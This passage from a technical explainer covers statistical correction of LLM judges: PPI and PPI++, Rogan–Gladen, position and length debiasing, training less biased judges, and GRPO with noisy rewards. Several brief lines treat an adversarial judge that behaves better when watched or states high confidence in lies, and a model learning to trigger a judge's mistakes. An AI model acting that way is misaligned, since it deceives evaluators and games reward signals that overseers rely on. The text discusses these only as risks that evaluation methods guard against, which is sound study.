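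$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p_N - (\hat p_n - \bar y).$$

Here $\hat p_N$ is the share of the $N$ unlabelled outputs that the judge accepts, $\hat p_n$ is the share of the $n$ labelled outputs that it accepts, and $\bar y$ is the share of the labelled outputs that are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs. It also accepts 62% of 200 labelled outputs, but only 50% of those 200 are correct. The judge overscores the labelled outputs by 12 points, and subtracting this from 60% gives an estimate of 48%.

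PPI does not require the judge to have the same error rates on every question. It also offers some protection against an adversarial judge. If the user collects all the verdicts before randomly choosing which outputs to label, the judge cannot behave better on the labelled ones. The estimated average is then unbiased whatever the judge did, although it can still fail to reveal a rare but harmful lie.

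A poor judge adds noise, however, and PPI can end up less precise than the labels alone. The tuned version, PPI++, deals with this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar y + \lambda(\hat p_N - \hat p_n).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives PPI, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the best weight in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. When there are many more verdicts than labels, this weight is the share of accepted outputs that are correct minus the share of rejected outputs that are correct. For the 0.9/0.7 judge and a model that is right half the time, these shares are 75% and 12.5%, so $\lambda$ is 0.625. In the example, the judge accepted outputs in the labelled sample slightly more often than the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. PPI++ therefore multiplies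 the 2-point difference in acceptance rates by 0.625 and lowers the 50% estimate from the labels by the result, to about 48.8%.

The best weight $\lambda$ for a misleading judge is negative. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a weight between 0 and 1, but anyone who enforces those limits will ignore a misleading judge instead of inverting its scores.

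Chen and colleagues also study an estimator based on the efficient influence function (EIF), which statisticians use to find the most precise estimate that a given kind of data allows. The user first learns from the labels how often accepted and rejected outputs are correct, then replaces each verdict with the corresponding frequency and averages the results. Finally, the user removes any remaining bias with the labels. For accept-or-reject verdicts, this estimator is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples, but the two differ when the judge gives grades. If the step from four stars to five means a much bigger improvement than the step from three to four, a single $\lambda$ can't account for that, but the EIF estimator can learn a separate value for each grade.

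The table gives the 95% margins these formulas imply for 200 labels, unlimited verdicts and a true accuracy of 50%. The first judge is the 0.9/0.7 judge, and the second is right 60% of the time on both kinds of output.

| Method | Margin with J = 0.6 | Margin with J = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.9 | ±34 |
| PPI | ±6.0 | ±8.8 |
| PPI++ or EIF | ±5.5 | ±6.8 |

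In simulations from January 2026, Chen and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs at a time, labelled 1–10% of them, and varied the model's accuracy and the judge's error rates. When the judge was equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs, PPI++ and EIF typically gave intervals 35–55% narrower than PPI. When the judge was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

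Every method did worse on real data. Chen and colleagues took three sets of 414 to 494 human votes from Chatbot Arena, each comparing Claude Opus 4 with another model, and used a tenth of each set as labels. The judges had a J between 0.14 and 0.46. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly uninformative. PPI++ and EIF gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide. But the standard formula gives a width of about 24 to 26 points using the 41 to 49 labels alone, so these judges do not seem to have added any precision.

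In other tests, the gains were modest or absent. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a judge with a bias of about 13 points on a safety benchmark. PPI methods removed the bias and gave 90% intervals 16–20% narrower than labels alone, equivalent to having roughly 40–55% more labels. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares judges' scores with workers' ratings, using the judge brought no consistent gain, and the intervals were wider than those from labels alone at every budget. Recalibrating the judges' scores did cut their average bias to 0.003 or less. But predicting the same constant for every output did about as well, so a small average bias doesn't show that a judge's scores are informative.

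The guarantees behind PPI++ also hold only for reasonably large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets a minimum of 15 labels for its software, citing earlier evidence that PPI can do worse than ordinary statistics with very few labels. Above that minimum, its nine PPI-based tests controlled their false alarm rates in simulations that combined several judge biases.

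### Using bounds on the judge's error rates

If the user knew both error rates exactly, only the first term of the Rogan–Gladen variance would remain, and enough verdicts from the judge would determine the model's accuracy to any desired precision. Approximate knowledge of the rates should therefore help too. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of outputs, and the user knows only that its TPR is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its FPR between 0.25 and 0.35. The true accuracy must then be between about 42% and 58%, even if the user has no labeled outputs from this model.

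Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine such bounds with labels. They start from maximum likelihood, which finds the values of $\theta$, TPR and FPR that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. With few labels, this can produce implausible error rates that happen to fit the sample. Their constrained version restricts TPR and FPR to an interval each.

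The bounds can come from outside knowledge, but in the experiments they come from the labels. Shen and colleagues compute a 75% credible interval for each rate, a range that contains the rate with 75% probability given the labels and a neutral starting assumption. If the judge accepted 9 of 10 correct outputs, the interval for its TPR runs from about 0.71 to 0.94. If it accepted 90 of 100, the additional labels narrow the interval to about 0.86 to 0.93.

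Bounds that exclude the true value bias the estimate, and more data will not remove that bias. Shen and colleagues studied the tradeoff between bias and noise in the simpler case where the user fixes each rate at a single, slightly wrong value. With few labels, the resulting estimate is still better than an unconstrained one, because fixing the rates reduces noise more than it adds bias, but with many labels the unconstrained estimate is better. When failures are rare, as they are for most modern models, accuracy matters most for the rate at which the judge flags good outputs as failures.

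In tests on toxic-comment classification and unsafe chatbot answers, the constrained method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and EIF, which is roughly the effect of having 10% more labels. A version that split the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated separate rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest. The theory does not fully cover either result, because the method uses the same labels to set the bounds and to fit the model within them.

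### Reusing one correction for several models

Rogan–Gladen might not need new labels for each model, an advantage that could outweigh its wide intervals. PPI++ needs labelled outputs from every model under evaluation, but if a judge's TPR and FPR are the same for every model, a Rogan–Gladen user can measure them once and reuse them for new models.

Lee and colleagues show that this works when the new model differs from the old one only in how often it is correct. Suppose the user calibrates the 0.9/0.7 judge on a model that is right 75% of the time. The judge's average bias on that model is zero, so PPI would make no correction. The judge then gives a raw score of 60% to a second model that is right 50% of the time. PPI with the first model's labels would leave that score unchanged, while Rogan–Gladen would correct it to 50%.

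But the judge may find one model's mistakes harder to spot than another's. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 55%, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from both. It accepts 30% of A's wrong answers but 50% of B's, which are more persuasive. The raw scores are 66% for A and 72% for B. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on A gives 60% for A and 70% for B, so the correction widens the worse model's apparent lead from six points to ten.

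If the correction uses the same rates for every model and J is positive, it only shifts and stretches the raw scores, so it can't change their order. If the judge has reversed a ranking, the correction keeps the reversal and makes the gap look larger.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's.

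| Method, with Gemma 4 31B as judge | Gemma 3's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −11.5 points | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +13.7 | +4.2 to +22.4 |

The shared correction divides the raw difference by Qwen's J, which gives −11.5/0.528 = −21.8. With Mistral Large as the judge, this correction put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overestimated Gemma 3's lead, and with twice as many labels its interval of +8.2 to +18.5 missed the true value.

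Fiedler also ran simulations, published in May 2026, in which one model was truly five points better than the other. The judge had a J of 0.3 on the first model and between 0.3 and 0.6 on the second. As the gap between the two values grew, the shared correction became more biased, until the corrected scores were less accurate than the raw ones. PPI++ with separate labels stayed comparatively stable. It cannot be used with another model's labels to save money, because it would then be unbiased only with the weight $\lambda = 1/J$, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen.

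The obvious precaution is to measure J separately for each model and share the correction only if the values agree. This requires labels from every model, which removes much of the benefit of sharing. The values can also appear to agree when the shared correction is wrong. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, at 0.3 points apart, and the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points with one judge and 8.9 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded a tie.

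Sometimes a transfer failure is obvious because the corrected accuracy is impossible. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the correction to 35 accuracy figures, and 30 came out above 100%. For 28 of those, the whole confidence interval was above 100%. The intervals already accounted for sampling error in the measured rates, so the more likely explanation is that the rates did not apply to the data. Most transfer failures are harder to notice because they produce plausible numbers.

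### Judging a model stronger than the judge

If each new model needs its own labels, the remaining question is how many of them a judge can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the answer depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Adding unlimited verdicts to a set of labels is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of labels by

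$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \text{where } \rho^2 = \frac{J^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}.$$

No unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and a random sample of labels can do better, and PPI++ reaches this limit. For the 0.9/0.7 judge and a model that is right half the time, $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 320 labels alone.

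Dorner and colleagues then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half whenever

$$0.5 \le \text{judge's accuracy} \le \theta,$$

where the judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts on this model's outputs that are right. In that case $\tau$ is at most 2. A judge that errs at least as often as the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of labels needed, even if it grades a billion outputs.

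Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and three judges each give 50 wrong verdicts on its answers. All three are 95% accurate, but they differ in where they make their mistakes.

| Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Correct answers rejected (of 950) | Each label is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.90 labels |
| 25 | 25 | 1.29 labels |
| 50 | 0 | 1.00 label |

The first judge is close to the limit. It rejects all 50 failures the user is trying to count, but it also rejects 50 correct answers, and only labels can show how many of its 100 rejections are false alarms. The second judge happens to give the model exactly the right score of 95%, but the user cannot know this without labels, and the judge reduces the number of labels needed by only 22%. The third judge accepts every answer and saves no labels.

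High accuracy does not guarantee correct rankings either. If a judge agrees with the truth on 85% of outputs, its bias can be as large as 15 points in either direction, so the raw scores are sure to rank two models correctly only if their true accuracies differ by more than 30 points. The worst case is using a weaker model's answers as the answer key. Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the weaker model gets 84 right. A stronger model gets the same 84 right and ten more. It matches the key on those 84 and on the six questions that both get wrong, so it scores 90%, while a copy of the weaker model would score 100%. On the stronger model's answers, this judge has a TPR of 84/94 and an FPR of 1, so its J is about −0.11. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, such a key exactly reverses the ranking of all models that are right wherever the judge is right.

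They also measured the possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With accept-or-reject verdicts, $\tau$ stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often far below 2. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict raised $\tau$, but it still stayed under 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 this way.

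The limit does not cover biased methods such as constrained likelihood, although the gains reported for that method are small. It also does not apply when the user already knows the judge's error rates, but for a new model this usually means assuming that the old rates still hold. The most useful exception is a judge that checks answers better than the model produces them. If the judge makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the limit for PPI++ rises to $2/\varepsilon$. An evaluator who would otherwise need 400 expert labels needs at least 200 with a judge that errs as often as the model, but might need only 20 with one that errs a tenth as often.

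## Removing known biases from single verdicts

Suppose 50 of 100 outputs are correct and the judge from the last section accepts 60. Correcting the average shows that about 15 of the acceptances are wrong, but not which 15. Ranking several drafts of one answer and training a model both depend on the individual verdicts, so correcting the average is not enough for either.

Applying the average correction to each verdict doesn't help. With an FPR of 0.3 and a J of 0.6, the formula $(r - \text{FPR})/J$ turns every acceptance into 1.17 and every rejection into −0.5. The rewards have the right average, but GRPO normalizes them within each group, so the advantages are the same as without the correction.

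To correct a single verdict, the user needs to know something about what distorted it, such as the order or length of the answers.

### Swapping the order

Judges that compare two answers often favour one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) describes a test in which three judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent results. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 order-dependent results, with 68 favouring the second position and 38 the first.

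Suppose a judge prefers answer A with probability 0.80 when A comes first, and prefers B with probability 0.60 when B comes first. A therefore wins with probability 0.40 when it comes second. The correction works with log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 1.39 for 0.80 and −0.41 for 0.40. Let $q$ be the judge's preference for A without any position bias, and let $b$ be a fixed bonus for whichever answer comes first. Then

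$$q + b = 1.39, \qquad q - b = -0.41.$$

Adding the equations cancels the bias and gives $q = 0.49$, so A's corrected probability is $1/(1+e^{-0.49})$, or about 0.62. Subtracting them gives $b = 0.90$, which means the judge would pick the first of two equally good answers 71% of the time.

Averaging A's two probabilities gives 0.60, which is close to the log-odds result, but the gap between the two methods grows with the bias. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time and would prefer A with probability 0.80 without that bias. A then wins 97% of the time in first position and 31% in second. The plain average is 0.64, while the log-odds method recovers 0.80.

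*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for answers of nearly equal quality, averaging shrinks the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality by a factor of $1 - D^2$, where $D$ is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equal answers than the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has a $D$ of 0.8 and appears only 36% as sensitive as it is. The formula closely matched the shrinkage for 15 real judges on new questions. This effect can lead users to discard useful judges. In one dataset, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges for sensitivity, but 15th once the statistical model included position. On MT-Bench, the same adjustment moved GPT-4 above claude-v1, matching the ranking from human votes.

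Many judges return a verdict without a probability. A common rule, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to accept a verdict if it stays the same after the swap and record a tie otherwise. If the judge in the first example draws each verdict at random with the stated probabilities, it picks A both times in 32% of cases and B both times in 12%. The other 56% become ties.

In some of those ties, the judge does know which option is better. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to choose between an original piece of machine learning research and a version with a planted flaw. They often chose correctly in only one of the two presentation orders. But when Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly, its explanation identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so most of those choices were not lucky guesses.

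A user doesn't have to show every pair in both orders. If the judge sees A before B, B before C and C before A, the log-odds in favour of the first answer add up to

$$(s_A - s_B + b) + (s_B - s_C + b) + (s_C - s_A + b) = 3b,$$

where the $s$ terms are the judge's scores for the answers. The scores cancel, which reveals the bias, provided that it is the same for every pair. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give the general condition for when a set of comparisons determines the bias. They also tested five order-sensitive judges on data in which only 5% of comparisons had the less common order. Rankings that accounted for order remained stable, while rankings from pooled verdicts that ignored it became much worse.

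### When swapping fails

The calculation assumes that A and B gain equally from coming first. If A gains 1.39 and B gains only 0.41, two equally good answers produce the same probabilities as in the first example, and the corrected 0.62 is wrong. This could happen if a polished answer sets the standard for the answer after it, while a plain one does not. Two measurements cannot determine three unknowns, so the user would need trusted labels or some other information to detect the error.

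*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when answers are close in quality. This is consistent with the additive model, in which a constant bonus of 0.90 raises a 50% preference to 71% but a 95% preference only to 98%.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies the same subtraction to verdicts on a five-step scale from −2 ("B much better") to 2 ("A much better"), and warns that the scale's limits can distort the result near either end. If the true preference for A is 2 and the position bonus is 1, the first verdict should be 3 but can only be 2. The swapped verdict is −1, so the calculation gives a preference of 1.5 instead of 2. In the extreme case, a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same two verdicts for every pair, and no correction can recover a preference from them.

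Removing position bias also does not guarantee better judgments. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that favour certain positions in a list of possible scores. Rotating the list evened out the bias but clearly improved agreement with people in only 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the judges that started out most biased.

### Controlling for length

Swapping the order of two answers cannot remove a preference for long ones, because an answer is equally long in either position. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known remedy for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition, but the paper found that it scored 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be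 concise.

They fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

$$\text{log-odds of winning} = \theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\gamma_x.$$

The first term is the model's general quality relative to the baseline. In the second, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s$ is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length has less effect as the difference grows. The third term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. With the length term set to zero, the formula predicts how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

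We can make the same subtraction for a single comparison. If $\phi = 1$ and an answer is one standard deviation longer than its rival, length contributes 0.76 to the log-odds. Subtracting that lowers a 70% preference for the longer answer to 52%.

With length control, the baseline's scores under the two instructions ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Scores could still be manipulated somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) showed that just asking a model for different lengths moved its length-controlled score between 23% and 29%.

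### When length is a sign of quality

A longer answer may be better because it includes a necessary step or a warning. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone cannot distinguish a real advantage like this from the judge's bias if each answer has its own unknown quality. Suppose a judge gives detailed answers an advantage of 1 in log-odds. The judge could be biased by 1, or the detailed answers could really be better by 1, and both explanations predict the same verdicts. On 48 sets of real verdicts, every possible size of the bias fitted equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. Position bias does not have this problem because the same answer can appear in both positions.

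The AlpacaEval regression produces an estimate only by assuming that a model's answers are equally good once instruction difficulty is taken into account. If a model writes more when it has more to say, the regression can count the extra quality as length bias. To show how someone could exploit this, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the answers were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Length control raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the failures to the answers' short length. Penalizing large values of $\phi$ reduced the score to 12.2%.

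Xu and colleagues measured the benefits and harms of correcting for elaboration, using answers assembled from true and false statements plus extra wording that added no content. Judges had to find the five best of 30 answers. When elaboration was unrelated to quality, the correction raised the share found by Llama-3.1-8B from 50% to 82%. It did not help the best recent judges, and it lowered the share found by a simulated unbiased judge from 86% to 79%. The benefit shrank as the correlation between elaboration and quality increased, and the correction became harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

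They suggest two ways around the problem. If the evaluator can produce a short and a long version of the same content, any preference between the two must be bias. Otherwise, the user can check against a few trusted labels whether the correction makes the judge more accurate, and apply it only if it does. With ten or more labels, this test never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, but the data were limited, so the true rate could be as high as 6%.

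### Training a less biased judge

The methods so far adjust a judge's verdicts from outside. Developers can also train the judge itself to ignore irrelevant features. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on a dataset they call FairJudge-16K. They rewrote existing evaluation records so that each contained the task, two answers, explicit criteria, reasoning and a verdict. The training had three stages:

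- **Imitation:** The model learned to reproduce the reasoning and verdicts while following the criteria.
- **Preference training:** The model saw pairs of judgments on the same case after changes to features such as answer order, length or formatting. It learned to prefer the judgment that followed the criteria over the one that showed a bias.
- **Reinforcement learning:** The model earned rewards for verdicts that matched the reference scores, and for staying consistent between scoring answers one at a time and comparing them directly.

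On PandaLM, a test set with human labels, the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with people rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the preference stage, which was meant to remove bias, agreement still reached 75.7%. The share of cases in which the judge's separate scores matched its direct comparisons rose from 60.6% to 65.5%. The judge improved on both measures, but Yang and colleagues do not report how much each bias shrank, and they did not test the judge on kinds of bias left out of its training.

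Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured bias more directly in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They took pairs of answers ranked by people and added one of 12 biasing features, such as a citation, a confident tone or a claim that most people preferred the worse answer. With these features added, 35% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 10% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

The training data came from a separate set of preference pairs. GPT-4o wrote additional bad answers that contained subtle errors and prominently displayed one of the biasing features. For biases of order or context, the new cases changed the presentation instead. GPT-4o then checked whether the original good answer was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new cases.

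They trained two kinds of judge on these data. The first kind writes out its verdict. It was trained to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples of each bias, then received reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts. The second kind returns only a score, and it learned to score the good answer above the original bad answer and the altered ones. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with and without the altered pairs.

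| Judge | Altered pairs in training | Correct verdicts lost to bias | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on biased pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a verdict | No | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Writes a verdict | Yes | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Returns a score | No | 30.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% |
| Returns a score | Yes | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |

Both trained judges did about five points better on the biased pairs than on the originals. A judge that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. Training probably created some bias in the opposite direction. Both the training data and the test attached stylistic features, such as citations and confident wording, to bad answers. A judge could therefore score well by treating a citation as a sign of error, and might then mark down a correct answer with a genuine citation.

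Despite these gains, the altered pairs lowered agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench, from 53.4% to 49.7% for the judge that writes verdicts and from 62.3% to 58.3% for the one that returns scores. Results on other general benchmarks were mixed.

Zhou and colleagues trained and tested on the same 12 kinds of bias, so their main results do not show whether the gains extend to new ones. One of their comparisons suggests that transfer may be limited. They trained a scoring judge with a simpler objective on OffsetBias, an older dataset whose bad answers look attractive but were not built around these 12 biases. This reduced the share of correct verdicts lost to bias only from 33.3% to 29.6%. Training with the same objective on data built around the 12 biases reduced it to 14.4%.

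### Passing uncertain cases to a better judge

When a bias cannot be removed, the user can still avoid relying on the verdicts most likely to be wrong. This requires knowing how far to trust the judge's confidence. A judge's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. The corrected probability of 0.62 in the order-swap example describes how often the judge would choose A without position bias. It is not the probability that A is the right verdict, because the judge might be wrong for other reasons.

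A calibration set can supply the missing link. One simple method fits a line to the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $c$ is the judge's stated confidence and $p$ is the estimated probability that the verdict is right. If the labels give $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a stated confidence of 95% corresponds to a probability of about 81%. A negative $\beta$ would mean that the judge is more often wrong when it is more confident.

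The user can then accept confident verdicts and pass the rest to a stronger judge or a person. Here is an imaginary judge's record on 1,000 outputs.

| Judge's confidence | Verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 | 10 |
| 80% to 95% | 300 | 30 |
| Below 80% | 200 | 70 |

Accepting every verdict would leave 110 errors. If a reliable expert decided the 200 cases where the judge is least confident, 40 errors would remain, compared with about 88 if the expert decided 200 random cases. For a judge that reports no confidence, the user could send the expert the pairs whose verdict changes when the order is swapped, instead of recording them as ties.

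The right threshold for sending a verdict to an expert depends on the costs of review and of error. If an expert review costs $10 and a wrong verdict costs $100, review is worthwhile when the judge's chance of error is above 10%, assuming the expert is always right. If the expert is fallible, review has to lower the chance of error by more than 10 percentage points.

If the user instead needs a guaranteed error rate, they can use a trusted sample to set the threshold. To be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of the accepted verdicts are wrong, they need 59 randomly chosen labels above the threshold with no errors, 93 with one error, or 124 with two. Trying many thresholds and keeping the most convenient one would undermine this guarantee, because one of them might pass by luck. To keep the chance of ending with too low a threshold below 5%, the user can start with the strictest threshold, lower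 it in steps fixed in advance, and stop at the first failure.

The guarantee covers only outputs like those in the sample. It can fail for a new model whose mistakes are more persuasive, or for a model trained against the repaired judge. An adversarial judge can also report high confidence in its lies. Even where the guarantee holds, the remaining errors are those the judge makes confidently, and no threshold will send them to an expert. The user should therefore have the expert also check a random sample of verdicts above the threshold.

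## Training on a judge whose errors are random

Nobody can review every verdict in a training run. Rad and colleagues trained a model on 10,239 programming problems, with eight attempts at each problem and two passes through the set, so each run used about 164,000 verdicts. But training can often succeed despite the judge's errors if they are random, because random errors favour no particular kind of wrong answer and so give the model nothing consistent to learn.

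### How GRPO turns verdicts into learning

The model writes a group of answers to one question, often eight, and the judge scores each one 1 or 0. As described earlier, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) standardises these scores: it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation to get each answer's advantage $A_i$. It then changes the model's parameters $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(y_i \mid x).$$

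Here $G$ is the group size, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\pi_w(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y_i$ to question $x$. The gradient $\nabla_w$ points in the direction that makes the answer more likely.

Because of the standardisation, only differences within the group matter. If the judge accepts all eight answers or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare verdicts more weight. If the judge accepts one answer of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, but if it accepts seven, each of them gets +0.38.

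Most versions add two restraints. Clipping removes the incentive to change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one round of updates. A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its starting version, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation.

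### Why random errors multiply the signal by J

Let $\theta$ be the model's accuracy on a question. A correct answer gets an average reward equal to the TPR, and an incorrect one gets the FPR. In a large group, the mean reward is therefore $p = \text{FPR} + J\theta$. Subtracting it gives

$$\text{correct: } \text{TPR} - p = J(1-\theta), \qquad \text{incorrect: } \text{FPR} - p = -J\theta.$$

With a perfect judge, the two values would be $1-\theta$ and $-\theta$. Random errors multiply both by $J$. If $J$ is positive, the average push is still towards correct answers, but weaker.

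Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor, because the judge's verdicts have a different spread from the true labels. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the whole update shrinks by

$$J\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}}.$$

For a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, J is 0.6. The factor is 0.61 if the model answers the question correctly half the time, but 0.375 if it does so 10% of the time. In the second case, the judge accepts 9 correct and 27 incorrect answers out of 100. Random errors therefore slow learning most on hard questions, where most of the answers the judge accepts are wrong.

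### Learning, drift and reversal

Rad and colleagues worked out what happens when these updates accumulate. In the simplest version of their model, an answer is either good or bad, and accuracy changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\theta^2(1-\theta)^2.$$

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction in which accuracy moves. If J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%. If J is zero, accuracy only drifts by chance, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero. Progress is fastest on questions of medium difficulty. The model makes no progress on a question it always gets wrong, because it never produces a correct answer to reinforce.

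As long as J is positive, errors change how long training takes but not where it ends, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate." A judge with a J of 0.5 would need roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

The experiments tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems before training. A program ran each solution against unit tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The accuracies are averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

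| J | Incorrect solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Every result goes in the direction the theory predicts, and so does the difference between the two judges with a J of 0.3. With groups of eight and an accuracy of 12.8%, the expected gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect answers is about 25% larger for the judge that errs only by rejecting correct answers, because its few acceptances stand out more.

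Training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisier runs were still behind, so the results do not establish that noise leaves final accuracy unchanged. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where accuracy would have settled.

The collapse at a J of −0.1 is also much faster than the equation predicts. At any given accuracy, this judge should lower accuracy about a tenth as fast as a perfect judge would raise it. Accuracy should therefore have fallen by less than a point in the time a perfect judge raised it by eight, but it fell by more than twelve. Rad and colleagues suggest one possible reason. As a model gets worse, it may write longer answers, and the training software gives zero reward to any answer it cuts off. That would add false rejections and lower J further.

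The theory assumes that updates are small and that the judge's flips don't depend on an answer's content. If the model can learn to trigger the judge's mistakes, J can fall during training and the prediction fails.

Rad and colleagues also ran their experiments without a KL penalty. With one, the model stops where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the starting model, and a noisy judge pulls less. In El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis, the final accuracy satisfies

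$$\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = \ln\frac{\theta_0}{1-\theta_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting accuracy. Suppose the model starts at 20% and $\beta = 1$. A perfect judge then takes it to about 68%, and the 0.9/0.3 judge takes it to about 46%, however long training lasts. With a strong penalty, noise does change the fate. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, a value used in some of the experiments below, the formula puts both endpoints close to 100%. Under such a weak penalty, a lower final score is more likely to mean that training was too short or became unstable.

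### Correcting the reward

Someone who knows the judge's error rates can replace its rewards with new ones that average 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. Let $u$ be the new reward for an acceptance and $v$ the new reward for a rejection. They must satisfy

$$\text{TPR}\,u + (1-\text{TPR})\,v = 1, \qquad \text{FPR}\,u + (1-\text{FPR})\,v = 0.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $J(u - v) = 1$. The solution is $u = (1-\text{FPR})/J$ and $v = -\text{FPR}/J$, which we can write as

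$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

Take a misleading judge with a TPR of 0.2 and an FPR of 0.7, so that J is −0.5. An acceptance becomes −0.6 and a rejection becomes 1.4. The expected rewards are

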